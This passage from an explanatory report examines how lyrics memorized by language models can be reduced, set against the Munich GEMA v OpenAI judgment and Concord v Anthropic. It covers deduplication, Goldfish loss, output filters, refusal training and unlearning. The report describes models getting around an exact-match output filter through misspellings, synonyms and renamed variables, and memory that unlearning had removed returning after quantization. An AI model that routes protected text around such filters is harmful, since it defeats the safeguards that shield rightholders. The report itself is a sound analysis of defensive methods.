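MinHash estimates this number without comparing the pages word by word. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The software keeps only the lowest number for each page. These two numbers match only if the sequence with the lowest number overall occurs on both pages. Every sequence is equally likely to be that one, so the probability of a match equals the overlap. The software repeats this with many hash functions and stores each page's lowest numbers as a short signature. The share of matching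 entries in two signatures estimates the overlap.

Lee and colleagues used signatures of 9,000 numbers, in 450 groups of 20. They treated two pages as possible duplicates if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group. For an overlap of s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

| Overlap | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 99.5% |

The software then compared the two documents in each flagged pair directly. It counted them as duplicates if the number of edits needed to turn one into the other was less than 20% of the length of the longer document.

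### Effects on regurgitation and quality

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4, a collection of English web pages, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows how much of the output was in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
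|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and in some tests they improved, with perplexity falling by up to 10%. Training also took less compute because the datasets were up to 19% smaller. Developers therefore have reason to remove duplicates even if they are not concerned about copyright.

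Deduplication was less effective when the researchers prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a document. If the document had duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original data reproduced the continuation almost exactly in over 40% of cases. The models trained on deduplicated data did this less often, but they still copied documents that had duplicates in the original data more often than documents that had none. Lee and colleagues suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

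Carlini and colleagues later examined the same three models and found that the benefit of deduplication depended on how often a text had occurred in the original data. For text repeated fewer than 35 times, removing exact repeats cut the share of memorized passages from 3.6% to 1.2%. For text repeated more than about 100 times, deduplication did not help. The researchers suspected that the software had missed many slightly different versions of these texts. If so, deduplication works least well for the most repeated texts, which are likely to include famous songs.

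### Current practice

Developers of documented models differ in how thoroughly they remove duplicates. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists several examples. The creators of the web collections RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400 removed exact repeats of 50 tokens and near-copies of whole documents. The creators of the open collection Dolma removed documents and paragraphs that matched exactly. The developers of the language models Gopher, Pythia and GPT-3 removed near-copies of documents.

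OpenAI used approximate deduplication for GPT-3 in 2020, well before it released GPT-4. It has not published how it prepared the data for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. If it used the same method for them, it was not enough to keep ChatGPT from reproducing the nine lyrics.

### Why two lyric pages both stay in

Suppose two websites carry the same 200-word lyric, but the people who typed it out made different mistakes, and 20 well-spaced words differ. Each page has 196 five-word sequences. Each differing word affects the five sequences that contain it, so 100 sequences on each page have no match on the other, and 96 remain shared. The overlap is

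96 / (196 + 196 − 96) = 96 / 296 = 32%

A typical threshold is about 80%, so both pages stay in the training data. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, the chance that the software would flag the pair for direct comparison is about one in 13 million. If it did, the comparison would identify the pages as duplicates, because 90% of their words are the same.

Fewer than twenty differences are enough. Four differing words leave an overlap of 81%, and five reduce it to 77%. Many programs ignore capital letters and punctuation, which removes some harmless differences, but spelling mistakes, dialect forms and abbreviated choruses remain.

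The search for exact repeats also fails in this example, because only nine words lie between one difference and the next. At about 1.6 tokens per German word, the whole lyric has 320 tokens, so six evenly spaced differences would be enough to prevent any 50-token match. Shilov and colleagues likewise found in their tests that 100-token passages with a few evenly spread changes would usually escape a 50-token search.

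Guitar chords have a similar effect even if every word of the lyric is correct. Suppose the lyric has 25 lines of eight words, and one website prints two chords above each line. The pages then share only the four five-word sequences within each line, or 100 in total, and the overlap is 29%. The longest match is a single line, far below 50 tokens. Different line breaks can also end an exact match, because a line break usually becomes a separate token.

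Text around the lyric can also make a duplicate harder to detect. If two pages carry an identical 200-word lyric but each adds 100 words of its own, such as comments or a biography of the singer, the overlap is only about 49%. The search for exact repeats would find the shared lyric, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### How much near-copies contribute

Experiments show that the near-copies deduplication misses still matter, because models do not treat each one as a new text. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted invented texts of 100 tokens into the training data of four small models, along with altered versions of each. They measured how easily a test could tell that a model had seen the original text, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. This gives each altered copy a weight, and one with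 a weight of 0.5 contributes half as much as an exact copy.

| Change to the copy | Weight |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10% of the tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Whole text paraphrased by another model | 0.13–0.34 |

The two lyric pages in the example differ in 10% of their words, so each would contribute roughly 60% as much to memorization as an exact copy. Inserted tokens reduce memorization even less, which suggests that a page with chords contributes nearly as much as a page without them. If 200 pages carry a song and deduplication removes half of them, the remaining 100, at 60% each, would still contribute as much as 60 exact copies.

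The figures come from invented texts and small models, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-4. They also measure whether a model shows signs of having been trained on a text, which is easier to detect than word-for-word reproduction. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they tried to extract the texts.

Paraphrases contributed little to memorization, and mostly through the words they shared with the original. A hundred articles describing what "Über den Wolken" is about should therefore cause much less memorization of its lyrics than a hundred imperfect transcriptions.

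Shilov and colleagues also looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed almost half of the original data by deduplicating documents. The researchers chose 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each and used a 5% sample to estimate how many near-copies each had. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further copies that differed by at most 14 edits per 100 tokens. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits.

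These passages show that a developer can discard half of its data as duplicates and still train on thousands of versions of the same passage. But they are extreme cases, and some come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes, so they do not show how many versions of a typical song remain.

Stricter settings would catch more of these versions but would also remove more useful text. Deleting repeats of 20 tokens instead of 50, for example, would remove common quotations, legal formulas and parts of ordinary documents. Comparing all passages by the number of edits between them would be more precise but would take far more computation.

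### Skipping tokens during training

If a developer cannot find every copy, it can change what the model learns from each one. The best-tested method is the Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. It leaves some tokens out of the training penalty:

loss = −(1/m) × Σ gᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

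Here gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and m is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess these tokens, and one wrong guess can make the rest of the output diverge from the text.

The software must skip the same tokens in every copy. If it skipped a random quarter each time, a model given 100 copies would still train on each token about 75 times. Hans and colleagues therefore used a hash of the 13 preceding tokens to determine whether to skip the next one, which gives the same result wherever those 13 tokens occur.

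An example in the Goldfish loss paper shows why skipping some tokens in training makes a model unlikely to reproduce a long text exactly. The example assumes that the model gives each token it has learned a probability of 99.9% and guesses each skipped token with a probability of 95%. Without the Goldfish loss, the model reproduces 256 tokens exactly in 77% of attempts. If training skips every third token, it does so in about 1%. For a 16-token passage, however, the rate falls only from 98% to 75%.

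In the harshest test, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each article 100 times. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss, and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, they trained a smaller model on 2,000 Wikipedia passages, repeated 50 times each among 20 billion tokens of other text. When training skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens, the model's continuations of these passages were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had never been trained on them.

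Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, but the method requires more text. A model that skips a quarter of the tokens needs about 26.7 billion tokens of text to learn from 20 billion. The method also doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce its training text. In the test with 100 articles, the matching words in the model's output formed sequences about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles. An altered lyric can infringe copyright if it remains recognizable, so preventing exact copies may not prevent infringement.

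*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the Goldfish loss on larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, that had seen the same passages 128 times. With ordinary training, the largest model reproduced most passages almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores above 0.95. With the Goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4, although training skipped only 2% of the tokens.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) used the Goldfish loss in further training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, skipping half of the tokens. Exact reproduction fell to about the level seen for text left out of the further training, though it rose slightly for the largest model, probably because that model had already learned the skipped tokens in its original training. The method therefore works best when used from the start of training and cannot be relied on to undo earlier memorization.

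### The Apertus models

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents two open language models of the same name, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers trained them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages and used the Goldfish loss, leaving 2% of the tokens out of the loss calculation. This was the first use of the Goldfish loss in a complete training run at this scale.

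To test the result, they added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, to the training data up to 128 times each. They gave the models openings of 50 to 5,000 tokens and compared the next 500 tokens the models produced with the original. Even for passages repeated 128 times, the average match was about as low as for passages that were not in the training data.

The Goldfish loss may not explain the whole result. The larger model was trained on the first set of passages during its first 9 trillion tokens, and 128 copies in 9 trillion tokens is the same share as 1.4 copies in 100 billion. In the *Hubble* experiments, which used ordinary training, exact continuations became more frequent only at about 16 copies in 100 billion tokens. The comparison is inexact because a 70-billion-parameter model memorizes more easily than the *Hubble* models did. Measuring how much the Goldfish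 loss contributed would require a second Apertus model trained with the ordinary loss.

The failures are more relevant to GEMA's songs. The models closely reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages, not counting tables, lists and similar text. All 22 came from famous works, including Shakespeare's plays, poems by Keats, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also occurred many times elsewhere in the training data, with different line breaks. A single extra token changes the hash, so the software skipped different tokens in different versions. The models could therefore learn from one version what they had missed in another.

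Song lyrics have the same weakness, and a chorus has another. The Apertus developers used the 50 preceding tokens to decide which token to skip, so in a 40-token chorus, every decision depends partly on the text before the chorus. If 100 articles quote the chorus, each after a different introduction, the software skips different tokens each time, and the model can learn all of them. With a hash of 13 tokens, only the first 13 tokens of the chorus have this problem.

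A low skipping rate also leaves many short passages untouched. The following figures assume that the software makes the same decisions in every copy.

| Share of tokens skipped | Chance that a 40-token chorus has no gap | Chance that a 300-token lyric has no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 2% | 45% | 0.2% |

Apertus's settings may therefore prevent a model from reciting a whole song but leave almost half of all choruses without a gap. ChatGPT's output for "36 Grad" contained an exact chorus and an invented verse, and the court found that output infringing.

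Hans and colleagues suggest using the loss selectively, with more gaps in text from risky sources. A developer could skip a quarter of the tokens on lyrics websites and none elsewhere, which would have very little effect on training overall. It could also remove line breaks and unusual characters before calculating the hash, so that more versions of the same lyrics get the same gaps. The model would still train on every token of lyrics quoted in articles and forums if the software did not recognize them as lyrics.

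Other changes to training are less mature. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes "memorization sinks", which assign a particular set of neurons to each text during training. Memorized wording should then collect in those neurons, where a developer can remove it with less damage to the rest of the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. In its usual form, the training program limits how much any one text can change the parameters and adds random noise to every step. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ by one text, the method ensures that

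P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′) + δ

for every possible result of training, where δ is a very small number and a lower ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, adding one copy of a lyric can make it at most about 2.7 times as likely that the finished model recites the lyric, apart from δ.

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. For ten copies, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives no useful protection. Differential privacy therefore suits a medical record that occurs once much better than a song that occurs on hundreds of websites. Hans and colleagues note that the method fails on repeated text, needs a lot of computation and can make large language models worse.

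### Leaving the songs out or licensing them

GEMA's first proposal is therefore only partly convincing. Deduplication takes little compute and clearly reduces memorization, and a single remaining copy would rarely be a problem. But the usual methods leave many versions of a famous song in the data, as well as quotations in articles, forums and books. "Effective" deduplication would have to find all of these, and none of the methods described here does so across trillions of tokens.

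For nine known songs, it would be easier to remove the lyrics altogether, because a developer that has the texts can search its data for them directly, without comparing every page with every other. It could delete any passage that shares eight consecutive words with one of the lyrics. In the examples above, this would find both the page with 20 mistakes and the page with chords. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports such a broad search, because new models stopped completing nearly all of the deleted texts only when the researchers removed approximate matches as well as exact copies.

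OpenAI would lose almost nothing by leaving out nine songs. Even a large repertoire would be a small part of the data. If a million lyrics had 300 tokens each and occurred 100 times on average, they would make up 30 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a collection of 15 trillion. OpenAI argued in court, in support of another copyright exception, that the nine lyrics were incidental and dispensable compared with the rest of its training data, which makes it hard for the company to argue that it needed them.

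The model would no longer be able to identify a song from a line or discuss a lyricist's choice of words unless it looked up the lyrics. It could still learn about the song from articles that do not quote it, and about rhyme and metre from poems that are out of copyright.

A developer would lose much more if it had to leave out every protected work that a model might memorize, as the strictest reading of the Munich judgment would require. Apertus was trained with a more limited exclusion. Its developers removed text from websites that had barred AI crawlers by January 2025, even if the text came from an earlier crawl. This reduced the English data by about 8% and the data in other languages by about 4%. The models still came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

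However, excluding websites does not necessarily exclude a song. OpenAI said it respected robots.txt files and still collected all nine lyrics from sites that did not block the crawler. GEMA objected that such a file can block pages but cannot be used to exclude a particular work. As long as one popular site allows crawling, its copy of the lyrics can enter the training data.

A licence would solve the legal problem without changing the model. It would have to cover copies in the model as well as in the answers, and altered lyrics as well as exact ones, because ChatGPT altered all nine songs. A licence from GEMA would cover only the works GEMA manages, so OpenAI would also need agreements with other rightholders.

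OpenAI accused GEMA of suing only to impose an unlawful licensing model. GEMA denied this. OpenAI also argued that a collecting society must grant licences on reasonable terms. If that is right, the argument supports GEMA's claim that OpenAI had a lawful alternative, although the two sides could still disagree about the price.

Deduplication, the Goldfish loss and the removal of lyrics all require a new training run. Haviv and colleagues would rather developers target infringing outputs than memorization itself. That would be faster and cheaper, but under the Munich ruling it would satisfy only the injunction against ChatGPT's answers. The lyrics would remain in the models, which the other injunction forbids.

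## Filters, refusals and unlearning

OpenAI can change what ChatGPT shows users without training a new model. It can check each answer before the user receives it, train the existing model to decline requests for lyrics, or try to remove particular texts from the parameters. OpenAI told LG München I that it takes many measures to prevent outputs that match training texts, but the judgment does not describe them. Both sides accepted that researchers have found no way to completely stop a model from generating such text or to completely keep the text from users.

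### How an output filter works

An output filter compares the model's text with a list of protected works. The simplest kind checks the finished answer and rejects it if it contains a long match. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an optional filter of this kind, which blocks suggestions that match roughly 150 characters of public code. After a rejection, the system can run the model again, but a model that gives a memorized text a probability near 100% will usually produce the same text.

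Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that acts earlier. Their method, MemFree decoding, checks every token before adding it to the answer:

1. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token, and decoding picks one.
2. The software joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the ten-token sequence in a list.
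3. If the sequence is on the list, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks another token.
4. If it is not, the software adds the token to the answer and moves on to the next one.

The output can therefore never contain a ten-token sequence from the list. Ippolito and colleagues took their list from the model's training data, but the same procedure would work with a list of song lyrics.

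The lookup has to be fast, because the software repeats it for every token. MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that are all 0 at first. For each sequence on the list, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the software sets those bits to 1. To check a new sequence, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of these bits is 0, the sequence is certainly not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is. With m bits, k hash functions and N stored sequences, the chance of a false match is about

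(1 − e^(−kN/m))ᵏ

The researchers needed only 1.6 gigabytes for the repeated sequences in the 825-gigabyte Pile. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

A filter for song lyrics could be smaller still. A lyric of 300 tokens contains 291 ten-token sequences, so a million lyrics contain 291 million. With 30 bits per sequence and 20 hash functions, the filter would take up about 1.1 gigabytes and produce about one false match per two million lookups. GEMA's nine songs would need about 10 kilobytes. Storage and speed are therefore no obstacle to filtering lyrics.

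### Near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on the GPT-Neo models. They prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared word sequences. MemFree made the output much less similar to the original, and the average score stayed near 0.6 for models of every size. But some outputs were still close enough that a reader would consider them copies.

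The models got past the MemFree filter without being instructed to. When it blocked the correct token, they continued with a spelling mistake, different punctuation, an extra space or a synonym, and then often returned to the original text. Copilot did the same with its own filter switched on. It also reproduced a well-known piece of code with French variable names when the prompt used French names. The researchers concluded that a filter for exact matches is necessary but gives false assurance, because it can block every exact match while the memorized text still reaches the user in altered form.

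Researchers at GitHub and OpenAI received the paper before it was submitted. People at OpenAI, which had developed the model behind Copilot, therefore knew of this weakness months before the company released GPT-4.

Changing every tenth token in a 40-token chorus leaves no ten-token match. The other 36 tokens can all be correct, and a listener would almost certainly recognize the song. That resemblance would be enough for the Munich court, which prohibited altered versions of the lyrics as well as exact ones.

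ChatGPT's answer for "Es schneit" shows how such variants arise even without a filter. It spelled the chorus's last word in three ways: as in the original, with an extra letter and with an apostrophe. The punctuation also differed, so a filter that compared the whole chorus character by character would have missed all three versions. Removing all punctuation first would make the version with the apostrophe match the original, but not the one with the extra letter.

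MemFree would have handled this answer better. The three spellings affect only the last word, and dozens of correct words come before it, so the filter would have taken effect long before the end of the chorus. The model might then have produced other variants, as GPT-Neo did.

A better filter would ignore capitalization, punctuation and common spelling differences, then measure how much of a passage matches. Plagiarism software already works similarly. The developer has to choose how long and how close a match must be to count. Copilot's threshold of about 150 characters would miss both the passage from "Männer" and the chorus of "36 Grad".

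The right threshold also depends on the kind of work. Haviv and colleagues explain that US copyright gives a factual news article "thin" protection, mainly against near-identical copying, but gives a work with many creative choices "thick" protection that can extend to rewording. A filter for exact matches therefore suits news articles much better than songs.

### False alarms

A stricter filter catches more lyrics but also blocks more harmless text. Ippolito and colleagues note that even ten-token sequences include common phrases. The title of one of GEMA's songs, "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" ("How lovely that you were born"), is about ten tokens long and is also a natural birthday-card greeting. A filter that blocked every ten-token match could stop ChatGPT from writing the greeting or naming the song, so the developer would have to exempt titles and common expressions.

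Filters can also block text that is out of copyright. In its original tests, MemFree blocked any repeated sequence from the training data, including passages from the Bible. Limiting the list to protected songs avoids most of this, but the list has to be accurate. In Germany, copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and a recent song may include lines from an old carol that anyone may use.

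OpenAI argued that the exception for quotations covered ChatGPT's answers. The court disagreed because a quotation has to serve a purpose, such as supporting an opinion or discussing the work, and in its view a language model cannot pursue one. On this reasoning, OpenAI has no legal need to exempt from its filters quotations that users did not ask for. The court also rejected OpenAI's arguments based on the exceptions for pastiche and private copying.

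A journalist may paste in a review that quotes two lines of a song and ask ChatGPT to correct the grammar. The journalist has a reason to quote the lines and supplied them in the prompt. Blocking the answer would make ChatGPT less useful without keeping the lyrics from the journalist, who already has them. A filter could allow lyrics that already appear in the prompt. The court did not have to decide such a case.

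When few answers contain protected lyrics, even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can block mostly harmless answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains protected lyrics, and a filter catches 99% of these but also blocks 0.5% of all other answers. In a million answers, it would correctly block 990 and wrongly block 4,995, so about five out of six blocked answers would be harmless. A developer can reduce the number of wrongly blocked answers by using a quick check first and a more careful comparison for the answers it flags.

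### Training a model to refuse

A refusal comes from the model itself. The developer collects requests for protected text, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model on these pairs. The developer can also have human reviewers rate refusals above answers that contain the lyrics, and train the model on those ratings. Both kinds of training change the model's parameters so that a refusal becomes the most probable response to such a request.

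OpenAI's Model Spec, a document first released in May 2024 that describes how its models should behave, uses a request for the lyrics of a popular song as an example. It recommends that the model decline to give the full lyrics and offer a summary or a short excerpt. The GPT-4o system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model from August 2024, states that the company trained it to refuse requests for copyrighted content.

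OpenAI's rule allows a model to offer a short excerpt, but the Munich court held that 15 words from "Männer" were enough to infringe. OpenAI could therefore breach the injunction even if its model followed the rule exactly.

GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for popular songs that Liu, Sun and colleagues made in 2024, but a test of this size can miss a low failure rate. A model that answers 1% of such requests with lyrics has a 37% chance of refusing 100 in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 100,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 1,000 answers with lyrics. GEMA's lawyers did obtain lyrics from GPT-4o through their custom agents.

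Models can also refuse wrongly, as when GPT-4 cited copyright for books that were out of copyright. A filter can look up whether a text is protected in a list that someone has checked, while a model has to infer this from general knowledge.

A model trained to refuse requests for lyrics may still have memorized them, so refusals and filters work best together. If the model starts to output lyrics anyway, the filter can catch them regardless of how the user worded the question.

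### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's parameters so that it no longer holds a particular text. Ideally, the model then behaves as if the developer had never trained it on that text. Training a new model from scratch without the text would certainly achieve this, but researchers look for methods that come close with less computation.

The most direct method reverses training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the penalty for the text:

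new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient of the penalty for the lyric

The push on the correct token's score is again proportional to 1 − P, but here it grows as the model gets worse. It is only 0.001 when P is 99.9%, but 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.99 when P is 1%. The method therefore starts slowly and then becomes hard to stop, and it can damage the model's general command of language. Developers usually add ordinary training on other texts to limit the damage:

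combined penalty = −penalty(text to forget) + λ × penalty(other texts)

where λ controls how much weight the other texts receive.

Stopping a model from reciting a lyric is much easier than removing all the information about it. In the earlier example of a 300-token lyric, a model that has memorized the song gives each correct token a probability of 99%, while a model that has never seen it gives 10%. The table shows the effect of lowering the first model's probabilities.

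| Probability of each correct token | Chance of an exact 40-token chorus | Information about the lyric that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (before unlearning) | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 96% |
| 50% | About one in a trillion | 70% |
| 20% | Practically zero | 30% |
| 10% | Practically zero | None |

At 50%, no ordinary test would produce the exact chorus, but the model would still hold most of the information about the lyric. Someone who tested it only by asking the chatbot for the song would wrongly count this as complete success.

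Benchmarks for unlearning therefore compare the altered model with one that never saw the text. Maini and colleagues did this in *TOFU* (2024) with questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained models on all 200, then tried to make the models forget some authors while remembering the rest. None of the methods they tested worked well.

*MUSE* (2024), by Shi and colleagues, is closer to the Munich case because it tests whether models can forget news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. Most of the eight unlearning methods it tests reduced word-for-word reproduction to some extent. All but one left strong signs that the text had been in the training data, and the methods often made the models worse in general. They also worked poorly on large amounts of text and with repeated removal requests, which a collecting society with a large repertoire would probably make.

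Some text removed by unlearning can also return when a developer rounds the model's parameters to save memory, a common step known as quantization. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge remained before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. The unlearning had changed many parameters so little that rounding erased the change. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that unlearning methods often failed to remove memorized passages and also weakened the models.

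OpenAI told the Munich court that unlearning a specific text "is not possible" in the present state of research, because nobody can undo training. These results support that statement as far as complete and reliable removal is concerned, but developers can make a memorized text much harder to obtain. OpenAI's own adjustments after the main training partly serve that purpose.

OpenAI also used the statement to explain why it could not completely prevent ChatGPT from reproducing training texts. The statement does not explain this, because a filter can block a text that the model still holds. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because if no one can remove a lyric from a finished model, a company that has to remove one must withdraw the model or train a new one.

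### Concord v Anthropic

US courts have dealt with such safeguards in the main American case on chatbots and lyrics. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in 2023 over about 500 songs. They objected to training on the lyrics and showed examples of lyrics that Claude had reproduced. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, Anthropic answered that any full reproduction was accidental and that it had always had filters and similar safeguards to prevent it.

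At the end of December 2024, Anthropic agreed to a partial injunction that commits it to maintaining its existing guardrails, and the court adopted the agreement, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. IPWatchdog's *Putting AI Guardrails Around Output* (2025) points out that the order did not settle the larger dispute over training. The order differs from the Munich injunctions, which forbid a result and leave OpenAI to work out how to prevent it.

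Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers a broader preliminary injunction in March 2025 because money could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal*. She also found at first that the publishers had not shown who was asking Claude for lyrics or that Anthropic knew about it. The publishers then revised their complaint to argue that Anthropic had developed its guardrails before the lawsuit and must therefore have known of the problem, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*.

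In October 2025, Lee allowed these claims to proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the guardrails enabled Anthropic to analyze prompts and answers, so it could plausibly have known of specific cases in which users obtained protected lyrics. Lee decided only that the publishers had alleged enough, and they still have to prove their claims.

OpenAI argued before the Munich court that rightholders who put lyrics online without restrictions had implicitly agreed to AI training. The court replied that rightholders could not be expected to foresee copies in a model when the developers themselves considered such copies undesirable and took measures against them. Removing these safeguards would hardly help a developer, however, since its model would then reproduce more lyrics.

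Both sides in the American case asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in spring 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers want the court to find that Anthropic infringed 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, and that neither use was fair use. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) says Anthropic argues that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in the answers. OpenAI made the same argument about users in the Munich case, but the court rejected it.

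EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard the case on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, she seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be too. Depending on what "mash-up" covers, the result could differ from the one in Munich, where an exact chorus still counted as infringement even though the verse was invented. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

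The publishers' second lawsuit covers about 21,000 works. Anthropic objected that the complaint contained no example of an infringing answer from Claude. A federal judge in California later dismissed the claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. GEMA avoided this objection by suing over only nine songs and submitting a chat for each.

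### What the two injunctions require

The injunction against ChatGPT's answers concerns text that reaches users, so a filter can satisfy it. The filter has to recognize altered lyrics and passages as short as the one from "Männer". It also has to act before the text leaves OpenAI's servers. Deleting a chorus after displaying it would be too late, because the answer would already have created copies on the user's device.

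No filter will catch every variant, but German courts would fine OpenAI for a missed chorus only if the company was at fault. A rare failure of a carefully tested filter would probably be excusable, but repeated failures that OpenAI knew about would not.

The injunction against copies in the models is much harder to satisfy, because blocking the answers leaves the lyrics in the parameters. The table compares each measure with the requirements of both injunctions.

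| Measure | Answers | Copies in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Enough if it also catches short and altered passages | No effect |
| Training to refuse | Fewer infringing answers, but no guarantee | Lyrics probably remain |
| Unlearning | Fewer infringing answers, but no guarantee | Uncertain, because information may remain |
| New model trained without the lyrics | Enough for answers from the model alone | Enough |
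| Licence that covers both uses | Enough | Enough |

It is uncertain whether unlearning would be enough, because the court did not say how much of a lyric has to be removed. Given the court's remark about full access to the parameters, OpenAI would need to test an altered model by examining its token probabilities, since repeated refusals or wrong answers would prove little.

Even a new model trained without the lyrics would need a filter if ChatGPT can search the web, because the chatbot could find a song on a website and repeat it. The injunction against reproducing the lyrics in a chatbot's output does not mention where the chatbot got them.

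OpenAI could not avoid the injunctions by changing its product alone. German courts presume that a company that has infringed copyright will do so again, and normally only a binding promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty, removes that presumption. OpenAI had made no such promise. It had withdrawn model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the judgment, but the court still issued an injunction naming that model.

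The injunction also applies to language models in general and mentions models 4 and 4o as examples of what had happened. It could therefore cover a later model that has memorized the same lyrics. The court made no finding about GPT-5, which OpenAI had introduced in August 2025, before the hearing.

The court refused OpenAI a six-month grace period because the company could have trained a new model in the year after GEMA's warning letter. It added that OpenAI could take a licence and that the public could still use other companies' chatbots. Under this reasoning, a company should prepare to lose a case it is still contesting, which is expensive when it means training a new model. The court refused the grace period for both injunctions. OpenAI had a weaker case for more time to fix ChatGPT's answers, because filtering nine known songs takes far less work than retraining.
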